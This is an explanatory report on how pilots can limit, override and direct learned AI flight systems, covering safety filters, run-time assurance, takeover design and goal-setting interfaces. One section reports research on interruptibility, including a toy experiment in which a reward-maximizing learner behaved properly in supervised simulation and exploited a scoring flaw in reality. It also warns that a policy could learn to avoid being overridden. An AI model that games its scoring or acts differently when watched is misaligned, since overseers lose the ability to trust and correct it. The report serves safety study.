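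The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan that imposes no requirements. According to The Air Current, its seven guiding principles all support introducing AI step by step. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from AI that keeps learning in use.

Weitering (2024) points out in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the FAA's roadmap gives no dates, whereas EASA's forecasts cooperation between people and AI this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The head of training at a flight school told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. The two accounts agree about 2050 but leave it unclear when airline pilots will first work with a learned system that acts.

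Manufacturers are also waiting for a joint technical standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but in late October 2026 the standard was still a draft and EUROCAE listed a new target of 31 December. EUROCAE is also preparing a report on human factors, due at the end of the year, and one on reinforcement learning, due in mid-2027. If these dates hold, developers will have a standard for building supervised models before they have the report on reinforcement learning, which produces the most surprising behavior.

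### Three positions on carrying the principles over

The European Cockpit Association comes closest to saying that the principles carry over unchanged. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, that AI must meet the same standards as any other system, and that a "black box" whose decisions nobody can trace is unsuitable. For now, it would not give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. On this view, a learned system that cannot be predictable in Billings's sense should be kept out of the cockpit, and the principle should not be weakened to admit it. The 737 MAX accidents support this argument, because the manufacturer had given authority to software that crews did not understand.

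However, pilots already accept autopilots and envelope protection with limited authority, so the association holds learned software to a stricter standard than pilots apply to written software. Its demand that learned systems meet the same standards as other systems would also ban them wherever those standards require engineers to trace each function to a written rule. EASA's conference paper maintains, without naming an example, that some learned systems reduce risks that conventional methods cannot. If so, a ban would forgo that safety benefit.

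EASA holds that the principles carry over but need new engineering. It treats the European rule on cockpit equipment, CS 25.1302, as a valid starting point for Level 1 and adds objectives for Level 2. This fits most of the principles examined above, which keep their purpose but need different means. The danger is that a manufacturer could document compliance with the objectives before anyone has good methods for actually meeting them. EASA cautions that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives.

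The third position is that the principles rest on a claim of human superiority that capable AI has weakened. In *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong observes that aviation has long assumed that people make the important decisions and machines help carry them out. Yi argues that air taxis are beginning to change this, and that regulators will have to both certify such systems and define how much authority they have.

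Billings relied partly on the claim that people have abilities computers lack, such as picking out signals from noise, reasoning under uncertainty and forming abstract concepts. None of the abilities he listed now belongs only to people. Learned systems find faint patterns in images and sound that people miss, and they can reason with incomplete information. His view that computers could learn from experience only in narrow domains is also out of date, since a single language model can now write software, interpret a chart and discuss a medical case.

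Billings's claim that people can cope with failures no designer foresaw is harder to judge. His best example was the Sioux City DC-10, whose crew steered with engine thrust. NASA later wrote software that controls an airplane with thrust alone, and a test pilot used it to land an MD-11 in 1995. So the crew's advantage was being able to do it before anyone had thought of programming it. A learned system might also improvise, even after its training has stopped, because it can still respond to new information. Researchers would have to test that ability on failures that the system's developers had not seen or trained it for.

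If AI turns out to be better than pilots at this, giving pilots the last word could make flying less safe. In the review that Wilson and colleagues cite, adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better alone. But Billings's argument from responsibility would still hold, because it doesn't depend on pilots being more skilled. A system that does better on average may also fail in cases that a pilot would find easy. Keeping the pilot in command protects against those failures only if the pilot recognizes them in time.

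Billings put the burden of proof on the designers of automation. Supporters of AI could object that regulators ask more of machines than of people. Airbus puts the rate for the newest generation of jets at 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, including those caused by crew mistakes. Even if an AI system only had to match that rate, it would take about 75 million flights without a fatal accident to show this with 95% confidence from experience alone.

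## How can a pilot limit or overrule a learned system?

No manufacturer can fly 75 million flights before asking for approval, so engineers put limits around a learned system and give the pilot a way to overrule it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish setting boundaries before a system operates from monitoring and correcting it as it runs. In their example, a car's emergency braking acts too fast for the driver to correct, but the driver may be able to set its trigger distance beforehand. A pilot needs both because a limit can take effect faster than a person can act, and the pilot can override the system in a situation for which nobody set a limit.

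### Limits learned in training

In a learned controller, the policy is the function from the observed situation to the action taken. Constrained reinforcement learning supplements the usual score, the reward, with a second one, the cost, for whatever the designer wants to limit. It searches for the policy that will

maximize E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost, and d is the highest cost the designer will accept. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. E means the average over many flights.

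A bound on that average can still allow serious violations on individual flights. Suppose the designer allows an average of 0.1 seconds per flight beyond 30 degrees of bank. Without discounting, a policy that banks too steeply for ten seconds on one flight in a hundred meets the bound exactly.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint. Training usually makes the policy safer but doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the limit on a given flight. The advantage is that engineers don't need an explicit model of the aircraft. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the method where an unsafe action does little damage.

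The pilot also cannot change d in flight, because its effect is spread through the trained numbers. Designers can work around this by training several policies and letting the operator choose one. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force prototype for satellites that works this way. The operator selects a policy trained before the mission, sets safety limits that separate software enforces, and can override everything with scripted commands.

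### Forbidding an action

Action masking applies a limit at the moment of action. The software removes the forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. In the notation of Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, each permitted action a in situation s gets the probability

π(a | s) / Z

where π(a | s) is its original probability and Z is the sum of the original probabilities of all permitted actions. Suppose the pilot forbids left turns.

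| Action | Original probability | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.55 | 0 |
| Fly straight | 0.25 | 0.25 ÷ 0.45 = 0.56 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.20 ÷ 0.45 = 0.44 |

The ban takes effect immediately, needs no retraining, and reliably prevents the left turn. But the new probabilities may be a poor guide to what to do instead, because they come from training in which the system could still turn left later.

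Suppose a storm lies ahead and the airport is beyond it to the left. In training, flying straight for another minute was worth 9 points because the airplane could still turn left afterwards. With left turns banned, flying straight is worth only 4, because the airplane ends up making a tight right turn close to the storm. Turning right now and going the long way round is worth 6 with or without the ban. Turning right is therefore better under the ban, but the rescaled policy flies straight 56% of the time, so it averages about 4.9 points (0.56 × 4 + 0.44 × 6) instead of 6.

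Rescaling is even less trustworthy when the pilot forbids an action the policy almost always chooses. If the original probabilities had been 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, banning the first action would send the airplane straight ahead three times out of four. Training would have done little to make the ratio of those two small numbers accurate.

Engineers can fix much of this by making the ban an input to the policy and training the policy under many different bans. If the software plans by searching ahead, they can apply the ban to every step of the search. Either way, someone has to anticipate the kind of ban.

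### Changing the command as little as possible

Masking suits a short list of choices. For a continuous command such as a descent rate, engineers can use a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one:

u_safe = the u that minimizes ‖u − u_policy‖², among all u that keep the aircraft in the safe set

Here u_policy is the policy's command and the double bars denote the size of the change. A state belongs to the safe set only if the aircraft can stay within its limits from then on. An airplane diving steeply 50 feet above its minimum altitude is still within the limit, but it is outside the safe set.

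If an airplane can slow its descent by 8 feet per second every second, about a quarter of a g, then from a descent of v feet per second it loses v²/16 feet before it levels off. At h feet above the minimum altitude, the fastest safe descent is therefore 4√h feet per second. If the policy commands 3,000 feet a minute, or 50 feet per second, the filter changes nothing at 400 feet above the minimum, where the limit is 80 feet per second. At 100 feet, the limit is 40, so the filter reduces the command to 2,400 feet a minute. The filter repeats the calculation many times a second, and the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the minimum altitude.

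This example ignores delays and wind, which a real guarantee must account for. Krasowski and colleagues note that the proof holds only if the model covers everything the real system might do that affects safety, and that "nearest" may have no meaning for separate choices, such as which of two airports to use. They tested masking, nearest-action filters and outright replacement of unsafe actions on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. These tasks are far simpler than flying an airliner, so the ranking may not carry over.

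### A safety filter on a fighter

The best flight evidence comes from Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. In September 2024 they tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that had flown the learned dogfighting controllers. The filter treats commands from a pilot and from a learned policy the same way, but because a human pilot supplied the commands in these tests, the flights do not show how a learned policy would behave with the filter in place.

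Guardrails does not search for the nearest safe command, which would take more computing. It blends the pilot's command with that of a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn:

u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

The software predicts the path the airplane would follow if the backup turn began now, and h measures the margin that path would leave. The constant β sets how early the filter begins to act. λ rises from near zero, when there is plenty of margin and the pilot has full control, to 1, when there is no margin and the backup has control. If the pilot pushes for 0.5 g near the altitude floor while the backup commands 1 g, a λ of 0.8 gives the airplane 0.9 g.

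Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on load factor, altitude and position. The airplane stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside its permitted airspace, but it exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the software's model of how the airplane responds was too simple. Singletary and colleagues nevertheless report a 100% success rate. Even a filter that failed one test in ten would pass 14 in a row about 23% of the time, so confidence in Guardrails has to rest largely on its mathematics, which depends on that same simple model.

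The tests also showed a trade-off between smoothness and the pilot's authority. When the pilot kept pushing toward the altitude floor, the airplane bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. Giving the backup more control near the limit would have reduced the oscillation, but the engineers chose to leave the pilot some authority. The pilot had almost no authority at the airspace boundary, where he commanded hard rolls toward the forbidden side for about 25 seconds and the airplane barely responded.

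### Monitor, switch and backup

In run-time assurance, a simpler, verified monitor checks a complex controller and replaces its command when a safety limit is at risk. Filters such as Guardrails are one form. The older form, often called Simplex, switches completely to a backup controller. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it can be simple enough to verify.

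ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns this into requirements. ASTM is a standards organization, and it wrote the document mainly for unmanned aircraft, though it allows that parts may apply to aircraft with pilots. The standard divides the work among four components:

1. An input manager checks the incoming data, including whether independent measurements agree with one another.
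2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behavior with a trigger threshold set inside the true safety limit.
3. A switch passes on the output of exactly one controller at a time.
4. A recovery function, the backup, keeps the aircraft within the limit and if possible brings it back to where the learned controller can resume.

The gap between the threshold and the limit has to cover every delay. In the descent example, an airplane descending at 50 feet per second needs about 156 feet to level off. If detecting the problem and switching controllers takes half a second, the airplane descends another 25 feet, so the threshold must be at least 181 feet above the minimum altitude. Extra margin prevents close calls but causes more unnecessary takeovers, and ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable false alarm rate.

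The standard also lets designers rely on the method only where the monitor can detect the problem and the backup can handle it. Height, speed and load factor are good candidates because software can measure them. A policy that flies a smooth, legal approach to the wrong airport would stay within limits on all three. Data checks can also fail, as the filter on a Qantas A330 did in 2008.

A person can fill either role. In the standard's example of automatic ground collision avoidance, the pilot is the "unassured function" that the software monitors. Engineers may also make the pilot the backup, but then they have to include the pilot's reaction time in the calculation. At the same descent rate, a pilot who needs five seconds to take over loses 250 feet before the airplane begins to level off. Bainbridge's objection applies here too, because a pilot who has only been watching may not be ready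 to take over.

Some engineers now want the recovery function itself to be learned. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (Demir, Cilan et al., 2026) presents a system for jet trainers that a pilot activates to recover from an unusual attitude. Control engineers and other experts who evaluated it preferred its behavior to that of conventional controllers. Their preference is a reason to develop the system further, but it would qualify as a recovery function under ASTM's standard only after someone had assured it to the required level, and run-time assurance was supposed to avoid the difficulty of doing that for a learned system.

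Filters can also affect what a policy learns. Hobbs and colleagues' satellite software enforces 14 safety constraints at once. In their training experiments, policies trained with the filter on came to depend on it to take over in risky states, unless the engineers penalized each intervention. Krasowski and colleagues also found that a penalty improved training. Without one, a filter meant for rare emergencies could end up intervening routinely. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reports flights of learned controllers with run-time assurance on small drones that stood in for spacecraft.

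### Taking over from a policy

In a full takeover, the pilot's commands replace all of the policy's. The X-62A's safety pilots could take over with a switch during the dogfights, in which, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the pilots never had to use the switch in 21 test flights. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the program's engineers had trained and tested the controllers for compliance with envelope protection and collision avoidance before formal methods of verifying them were available. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well a takeover would have gone, especially with an airline crew that did not expect one.

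In a partial takeover, the policy keeps some control. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways for a person and a machine to share control of robotic arms and similar devices. Each can control different movements, or the software can blend their commands with the same kind of weighted sum that Guardrails uses. Blending works badly when their plans are both good but different. If the pilot commands a 20-degree bank to the left to avoid a storm, the policy commands 20 degrees to the right, and the two commands are weighted equally, the airplane flies straight into the storm.

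Dividing the controls avoids this, but it can recreate the Nagoya problem. Suppose the pilot takes over pitch to descend while the policy still controls thrust and its goal is still to climb. The policy may add power, which raises the nose on an airplane with engines under the wings. A partial takeover therefore has to change the policy's goal as well as remove one of its controls.

Engineers can design the policy to stop during a full takeover or to keep computing commands that have no effect. Keeping it running makes it quicker to re-engage and lets the display show what it would do. But some controllers build up a correction for as long as an error lasts. If the pilot deliberately flies slower than the target speed, such a controller may be commanding full thrust by the time the pilot hands back control. To prevent this, engineers can feed the pilot's actual commands into the controller,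 so that its internal record matches what the airplane has been doing.

A learned policy can be least reliable just when a pilot hands control back to it. Pilots override a policy mostly when something unusual is happening, and they then fly the airplane to places the policy would not have taken it. For example, a policy might always begin its descent 120 miles from the airport. If the pilot takes over to stay above a storm and hands back control at 35,000 feet with 60 miles to go, the policy may have met this situation rarely or never in training, because its own choices had always avoided it. Krasowski and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning policies struggle in situations outside their training. Developers can reduce the risk by starting many training flights from positions where real pilots have left airplanes.

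### Handing control back

ASTM's standard allows the monitor to return control to the learned system automatically once that system's behavior is acceptable again. The standard requires designers to prevent harmful jolts when control is transferred and advises them to prevent rapid switching back and forth. In the descent example, the monitor could take control at 181 feet above the minimum altitude and return it only above 400.

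Returning control to the learned system automatically makes sense when a monitor took over, because the monitor can measure whether the reason for taking over has passed. When a pilot overrides the system, the software usually cannot detect why. The original MCAS activated again while the pilot still had reason to override it. A learned controller should therefore stay off until the pilot deliberately re-engages it. Before acting, it should check that the current situation resembles its training and display its first intended maneuver. It should then phase in its commands over a few seconds. If the pilot is holding 10 degrees of bank and the controller would command 30, the display should show the crew this difference before the aircraft starts to roll.

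These steps follow from the older accidents and from how policies are trained, but experiments with pilots would be needed to show whether they work. Hobbs and colleagues built an interface for overriding a learned controller but left studies with operators for later.

### When overrides become training data

When a pilot overrides a learned policy, developers can add the situation and the pilot's action to the training data, then train the policy to imitate the pilot in similar cases. EASA's current proposal would not let certified systems learn in service, so for an airliner this retraining would happen on the ground, between versions of the system.

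Correction by demonstration gives the policy examples from situations it handled badly. But the examples start only when the pilot lost patience, so they show how to escape from trouble better than how to avoid it. A flight without an override may mean that the policy did well or that nobody noticed a mistake. Pilots are also sometimes wrong, and a policy that imitated the first officer at Nagoya would learn to keep pushing on the column.

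A subtler problem is that interrupting a policy while it learns from rewards can change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts down the robot if it is outside and carries it in to protect it, so it earns nothing. If we ignore walking time, the robot earns 0.5 on average by going outside, so it learns to stay indoors.

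Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how much reward will follow each action. They update the estimate for the latest action using the reward r and the value of the next situation s′:

- Q-learning moves the estimate toward r + γ × (the value of the best action in s′).
- Sarsa moves it toward r + γ × (the value of the action actually taken in s′).

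Suppose the reward r is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a pilot overrides the best next action, worth 10, with one worth 4. Q-learning moves its estimate of the previous action's value toward 9, as if nobody had intervened. Sarsa moves its estimate toward 3.6, so the override makes the previous action look worse. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning still converges on the policy that would be best without interruptions, and that Sarsa in general does not. They fixed this by having Sarsa update with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

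The proof covers only a finite set of situations, and the learner must keep trying every action in each one. To allow this, an interruption must sometimes fail to take effect, although the chance of failure shrinks toward zero. Such failures are acceptable in a simulator but not in a real cockpit. The authors also left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly could be made safe in this sense. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient methods, a large family of these, as not safely interruptible without modification. Hobbs and colleagues trained some of their satellite controllers with a policy gradient method.

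The difference comes from the quantity that each rule optimizes. Many people attributed it instead to Q-learning's ability to learn about one policy while following another, but Langlois and Everitt showed that the repaired Sarsa learns about the policy it is using and still ignores interventions. Methods that simply search for the highest total reward take interventions fully into account, which can have alarming results.

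In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the software could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could either complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. A supervisor first ran the policy in simulation and stopped the real task if it exploited the flaw there. Over 100 training runs, Q-learning always tried to exploit the flaw in both places and was caught. Ordinary Sarsa chose to work in simulation, where the supervisor would not stop it. A method that searched only for the highest reward completed the task properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. The experiment is a toy with three situations, but this last result should worry a regulator who approves a policy on its simulator results. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning's low score was arguably preferable because it made the flaw obvious.

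The rule that makes a learner indifferent to overrides also makes it plan as if a banned action were still available, which is what went wrong with the left turns. It would likewise plan as if a jammed rudder still worked. Designers therefore have to decide how to present each restriction to the learner. The policy should learn to account for lasting bans, broken controls and fixed safety limits, which is why penalties for triggering a filter are useful. It should usually not learn from a pilot's overrides, because it could then learn to avoid being overridden.

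### Which authority conflicts recur

All four types of authority conflict from the older accidents can recur with learned systems.

| Mechanism | Conflict that can recur | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Limits learned in training | Automation the pilot did not know was acting | The policy avoids a maneuver the crew expects, and no display shows the limit |
| Action masking | Override without disconnection | The pilot bans left turns, and the policy reaches the same heading by turning right through 270 degrees |
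| Safety filter | Override without disconnection; automation the pilot did not know was acting | The pilot keeps pushing against the limit, or does not notice small changes to the command |
| Switch to a backup | Silent disconnection; repeated re-engagement | The crew thinks the policy is still flying, or control keeps passing back and forth |
| Partial takeover | Override without disconnection | The policy uses thrust to oppose the pilot's pitch command |
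| Full takeover | Silent disconnection; repeated re-engagement | The pilot disconnects the policy by accident, or it resumes while the reason for the override remains |

The Nagoya type of problem, in which the pilot overrides the automation without disconnecting it, is the most persistent, because masks, filters and partial takeovers all leave the policy running with some of its controls. A learned policy may also get around a restriction in ways that no engineer programmed. The A300-600's autopilot opposed the pilot through one known surface, the stabilizer, and investigators could trace exactly how. A policy with a dozen outputs has many more ways to pursue a goal the pilot has rejected, so testing one override at a time will not find them all.

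A learned controller certified as an autopilot would have to meet the 2006 autopilot rule, which already includes much of what a pilot needs to limit or override it. But a filter that adjusts the pilot's commands in manual flight could fall outside the rule's override clauses, as MCAS did.

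## How can a pilot tell a learned system what is wanted?

A pilot can tell a learned system what is wanted through an intent input, which is a goal, priority or plan from which the automation works out the actions. Limits and overrides rule out or replace particular commands. A ban on left turns, for example, doesn't specify whether the pilot wants to avoid a storm, save fuel or reach a hospital. An intent input leaves most of the commands to the machine, which helps when the pilot knows the aim but not the best way to achieve it. It also adds a new kind of failure, because the machine can stay within every limit while pursuing the wrong aim.

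Pilots already give the FMS a crude description of their intent when they enter a route and altitude limits. Many FMSs also accept a cost index, which sets the value of time relative to fuel. A higher index makes the airplane fly faster and burn more fuel. Near Cali, the FMS followed an entry that did not match what the crew wanted.

Learned systems can accept much looser instructions. In *ADEPTS*, Meta's framework for AI agents in general, D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) rank the ways of instructing an agent, from knobs with fixed options, to a target state, to open-ended language. Each step gives the user more freedom to describe a goal but gives the machine more ways to misread it. Under the framework, agents should therefore confirm the goal whenever uncertainty could change the outcome.

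### Calling a play

In 2007 Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that people should delegate to automation the way a sports team calls plays from a playbook. The players learn the plays beforehand, so a short call gives everyone a job, and the caller can still change a detail.

NASA built this into a ground station from which one operator follows up to 30 flights and helps any that get into trouble. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues) describes 13 plays for events such as a sick passenger or a mechanical failure. Choosing a play starts a diversion planner, with weights preset for that event, and brings up a checklist with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. The planner ranks the airports and shows the reasons in a table, using units such as nautical miles instead of abstract scores. The operator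 sends the new route to the pilot only after they agree on the airport, so they can catch a misreading in the table or on the map before the airplane turns.

In one example, the medical play recommended Cheyenne, which has a trauma center 3 nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the airplane, but its trauma center was farther from the runway. An operator who cared more about landing soon could raise the weight on arrival time and run the planner again. The passenger needs the shortest total time to treatment, including the ambulance ride, and neither the weight on arrival time nor the weight on distance to a trauma center quite captures that.

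Plays are quick to call, but somebody has to write them in advance. A crew with a sick passenger and a hydraulic leak might have a play for each problem but none for both at once. Plays could suit a pilot who directs several uncrewed vehicles and cannot steer each one. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns*, had German Air Force pilots try a design for this kind of delegation.

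### A diversion in numbers

Suppose a passenger may be having a stroke and three airports are within range. The planner scores each airport from 0 to 10 on fuel left at landing, weather and nearby medical care.

| Airport | Fuel | Weather | Medical care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| City | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Coastal | 4 | 9 | 7 |

It then multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.2 for fuel, 0.2 for weather and 0.6 for medical care, City gets 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.0.

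| Setting | Weights: fuel, weather, medical | Nearby | City | Coastal | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diversion | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 | Nearby |
| Medical play | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 | City |
| Pilot gives weather more weight | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.2 | Coastal |

In the last row, the pilot has seen the crosswind at City and moved 0.2 of the weight from medical care to weather. The recommendation changes from City to Coastal when the medical weight falls below 0.45. A pilot who sets it to 0.44 may not realize how close the decision was, so the display should show the runner-up and how small a change in the weights would rank it first.

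In a weighted sum, a very good score can also offset an unacceptable one. If fog closed City and its weather score dropped to 0, the medical play would still give it 7.2 points, ahead of Coastal's 6.8. Minimum fuel, runway length and landing weather therefore have to be fixed limits that apply regardless of the weights.

### What NASA's trials found

NASA made the weights visible because of complaints about an earlier version of the planner. In *Human-Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues' summary of the research program, one participant said, "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing," and relied more on personal judgment as a result.

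Brandt's team then had four dispatchers and two airline pilots work two 50-minute sessions, each with about six diversions. Only one session included the visible weights, the electronic checklist and the other teaming features. With these features, participants were more confident that they had chosen suitable airports, averaging 7.8 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.3 without them. They liked being able to change the weights. But their ratings of the planner's recommendations did not differ significantly between sessions, and they were reluctant to let the planner decide for them.

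People can be confident without being accurate, and because several features changed together, the trial cannot show how much the weights contributed. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (2017) reports that the features lowered operators' workload in the same kind of task, but that operators took longer to send flight plan changes. They may have been considering more options or had more controls to operate.

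NASA next put the planner on a tablet in a cockpit simulator, where 12 airline pilots flew three 15-minute problem scenarios with the features and three without. The pilots preferred the features, but their ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ between the two conditions. Battiste and colleagues write that pilots reported less workload with the features, which is hard to reconcile with those ratings. The pilots asked for clearer labels on the sliders and a voice interface that accepts natural language.

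NASA's programmers wrote the planner's knowledge by hand, so these trials tested a way of giving instructions but not whether a learned system would follow them. *HARVIS*, by Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues, describes a rerouting assistant for single-pilot aircraft that uses deep learning.

### Goals with unclear names

A slider or a ranking works only if the pilot and the designer mean the same thing by its label. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues tested a cockpit assistant that asks the pilot to rank passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort", then scores the possible routes on all three. Safety appears as a gray bar fixed at 100%, which the pilot cannot trade for anything else.

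Six airline pilots worked through a mock-up of a flight from Marseille to Munich in bad weather. They understood the criteria of comfort and profitability, but found "pilot cognitive comfort" hard to assess. A pilot might take it to mean few radio calls, while the assistant might measure it by counting heading changes. The assistant could then follow the pilot's ranking of the criteria exactly and still propose a route the pilot did not want.

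Offering several routes may help expose such a misunderstanding. The pilots generally rated a version that always offered three routes as more useful than one that offered a single route for minor threats. They decided faster with the single route, but Hentati and colleagues suggest they may have accepted it just because it was there. The study used a mock-up and only six pilots, so these results are only suggestive.

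### Policies with adjustable priorities

A planner can recalculate a weighted score in a moment, but an ordinary learned policy has its priorities fixed in training. Engineers can make those priorities adjustable by giving the policy an extra input, either a goal *g* or a set of weights *w*. The probability of an action *a* then depends on that input as well as the situation *s*, written π(a | s, g) or π(a | s, w). During training, the engineers vary the goal or the weights from flight to flight so the policy learns how the best action changes with them.

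A pilot might set a goal by entering a target state, such as 5,000 feet and 250 knots at a certain point. Since a learned policy may have no stored plan to display, the software can simulate the flight and draw the path the policy would follow. The pilot can then compare that path with the clearance before engaging the policy.

For priorities, engineers can use successor features, a method that separates what an action will lead to from how much each result matters. For each action, the software predicts the later totals of the things the designer has chosen to count, such as minutes and fuel. With ψ(s, a) standing for those totals, the value of the action is

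Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

which means multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose flying faster would save 6 minutes and burn an extra 400 kg of fuel. If the pilot values a minute at 50 kg of fuel, speeding up is worth 300 − 400 = −100, so the policy keeps its speed. With a sick passenger on board, the pilot might value a minute at 100 kg. Speeding up is then worth 600 − 400 = 200, and the policy accelerates without any retraining. The display can show the predicted 6 minutes and 400 kg, which a pilot can judge more easily than a weight. However, the predictions may be poor for weights unlike any used in training, and the pilot cannot give weight to something the designer did not count.

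Hobbs and colleagues tried this kind of method in STARS, the Air Force program for controlling satellites. They trained a policy for a simulated inspection task over a range of weights. The policy followed the operator's weights and still inspected well, while using considerably less fuel than the baseline policies.

Even so, the researchers did not consider live reweighting mature enough for the program's directability dashboard. The operator instead enters a preference, such as saving time or fuel, and sees the paths that several differently trained policies would take. The operator can pick one or substitute a manual plan, but afterwards has few ways to direct the policy.

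The safety filter is much more adjustable. Operators can drag its limits into order of importance, change their values or switch some off. A timeline is meant to show when and why the filter intervened. The dashboard therefore gives operators more ways to specify what the satellite must avoid than what it should achieve. Without trials, it is unclear whether these controls are enough to direct a mission.

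### Inferring the goal from what people do

Pilots reveal some of their intentions by what they do, so software could try to infer the goal and save them the work of entering it. One way is Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a goal, given an action, is proportional to

P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a pilot turns 30 degrees off the route. Before the turn, records of similar flights suggest a 95% chance that the pilot wants to avoid a storm and a 5% chance that the pilot wants to divert. Pilots avoiding a storm make such a turn 30% of the time, and pilots diverting make it 90% of the time. After the turn, the probability of a diversion is 0.045 ÷ (0.285 + 0.045), or about 14%. Software that acts on the more likely goal will therefore act on the wrong one if the pilot is diverting. There is no pilot entry to check, and the pilot can correct the inference only if the display shows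 it.

The European project MAHALO tested whether air traffic controllers would prefer advice fitted to their own habits. Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyzed data from 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand, all involving two aircraft at the same altitude on course to meet. Four to six weeks later, the controllers received advice on two of the same conflicts.

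The advice came in three versions. The personal version imitated the controller's own solutions, and the group version imitated those of the controllers as a whole. The "optimal" version came from reinforcement learning and did not use their preferences. Controllers saw the proposed heading before any aircraft turned and could accept or change it. In Sweden they could also reject it.

| Trial | How strongly controllers agreed with the advice |
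|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimal rated above personal and group |
| Italy, conflict B | No overall difference; ratings depended on how much explanation came with the advice |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimal rated above group |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group rated above optimal |

The inconsistency arose partly because "optimal" meant different things in the two countries. In Italy, the "optimal" advice was meant to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart and came early. In Sweden, it was meant to keep them more than 10 nautical miles apart and came later than most controllers would have acted.

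The personal version had a deeper problem because the researchers had only six solutions to each conflict from each controller, and most controllers did not solve it the same way every time. They sometimes turned a different aircraft, or turned the same one in the other direction. The personal models learned from these data performed so poorly that the researchers replaced them with models based on consistent patterns they found in each controller's choices. MAHALO therefore did not really test whether a machine can learn a controller's style.

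Westin and colleagues conclude that personalization makes advice more acceptable, but their mixed results do not support so strong a conclusion. They cite a clearer result from an earlier project, in which 16 controllers accepted disguised replays of their own solutions more often and more quickly than other advice. Perhaps people like their own solutions, but software cannot reliably infer them from a few examples. Neither experiment shows that the advice people like is the safest.

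MAHALO's most useful result is that more explanation did not make controllers accept the software's advice more, and acceptance tended to be lower with it. Once controllers could see how far apart the software meant to keep the aircraft, those who preferred a different distance tended to change the advice more. Westin and colleagues suggest that controllers might set this distance themselves, so that the software would not have to rely on an uncertain inference about what they prefer.

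Software can also estimate how much help a person needs. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called CODA that takes over minor tasks according to the traffic, the workload and the controller's estimated readiness. The readiness estimate could use brain and heart signals, among other sources. In one mode, CODA recommends an action and waits for approval. In a stronger mode, it begins the action and the controller can veto it. These modes resemble Billings's management by consent and management by exception.

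CODA never takes over the job of keeping aircraft apart, and its display shows who is responsible for each task. The paper covers the design and what controllers asked for, but not how CODA affects their performance. Further work could test whether controllers use the veto in time, since the stronger mode may start when they are busiest and least likely to notice.

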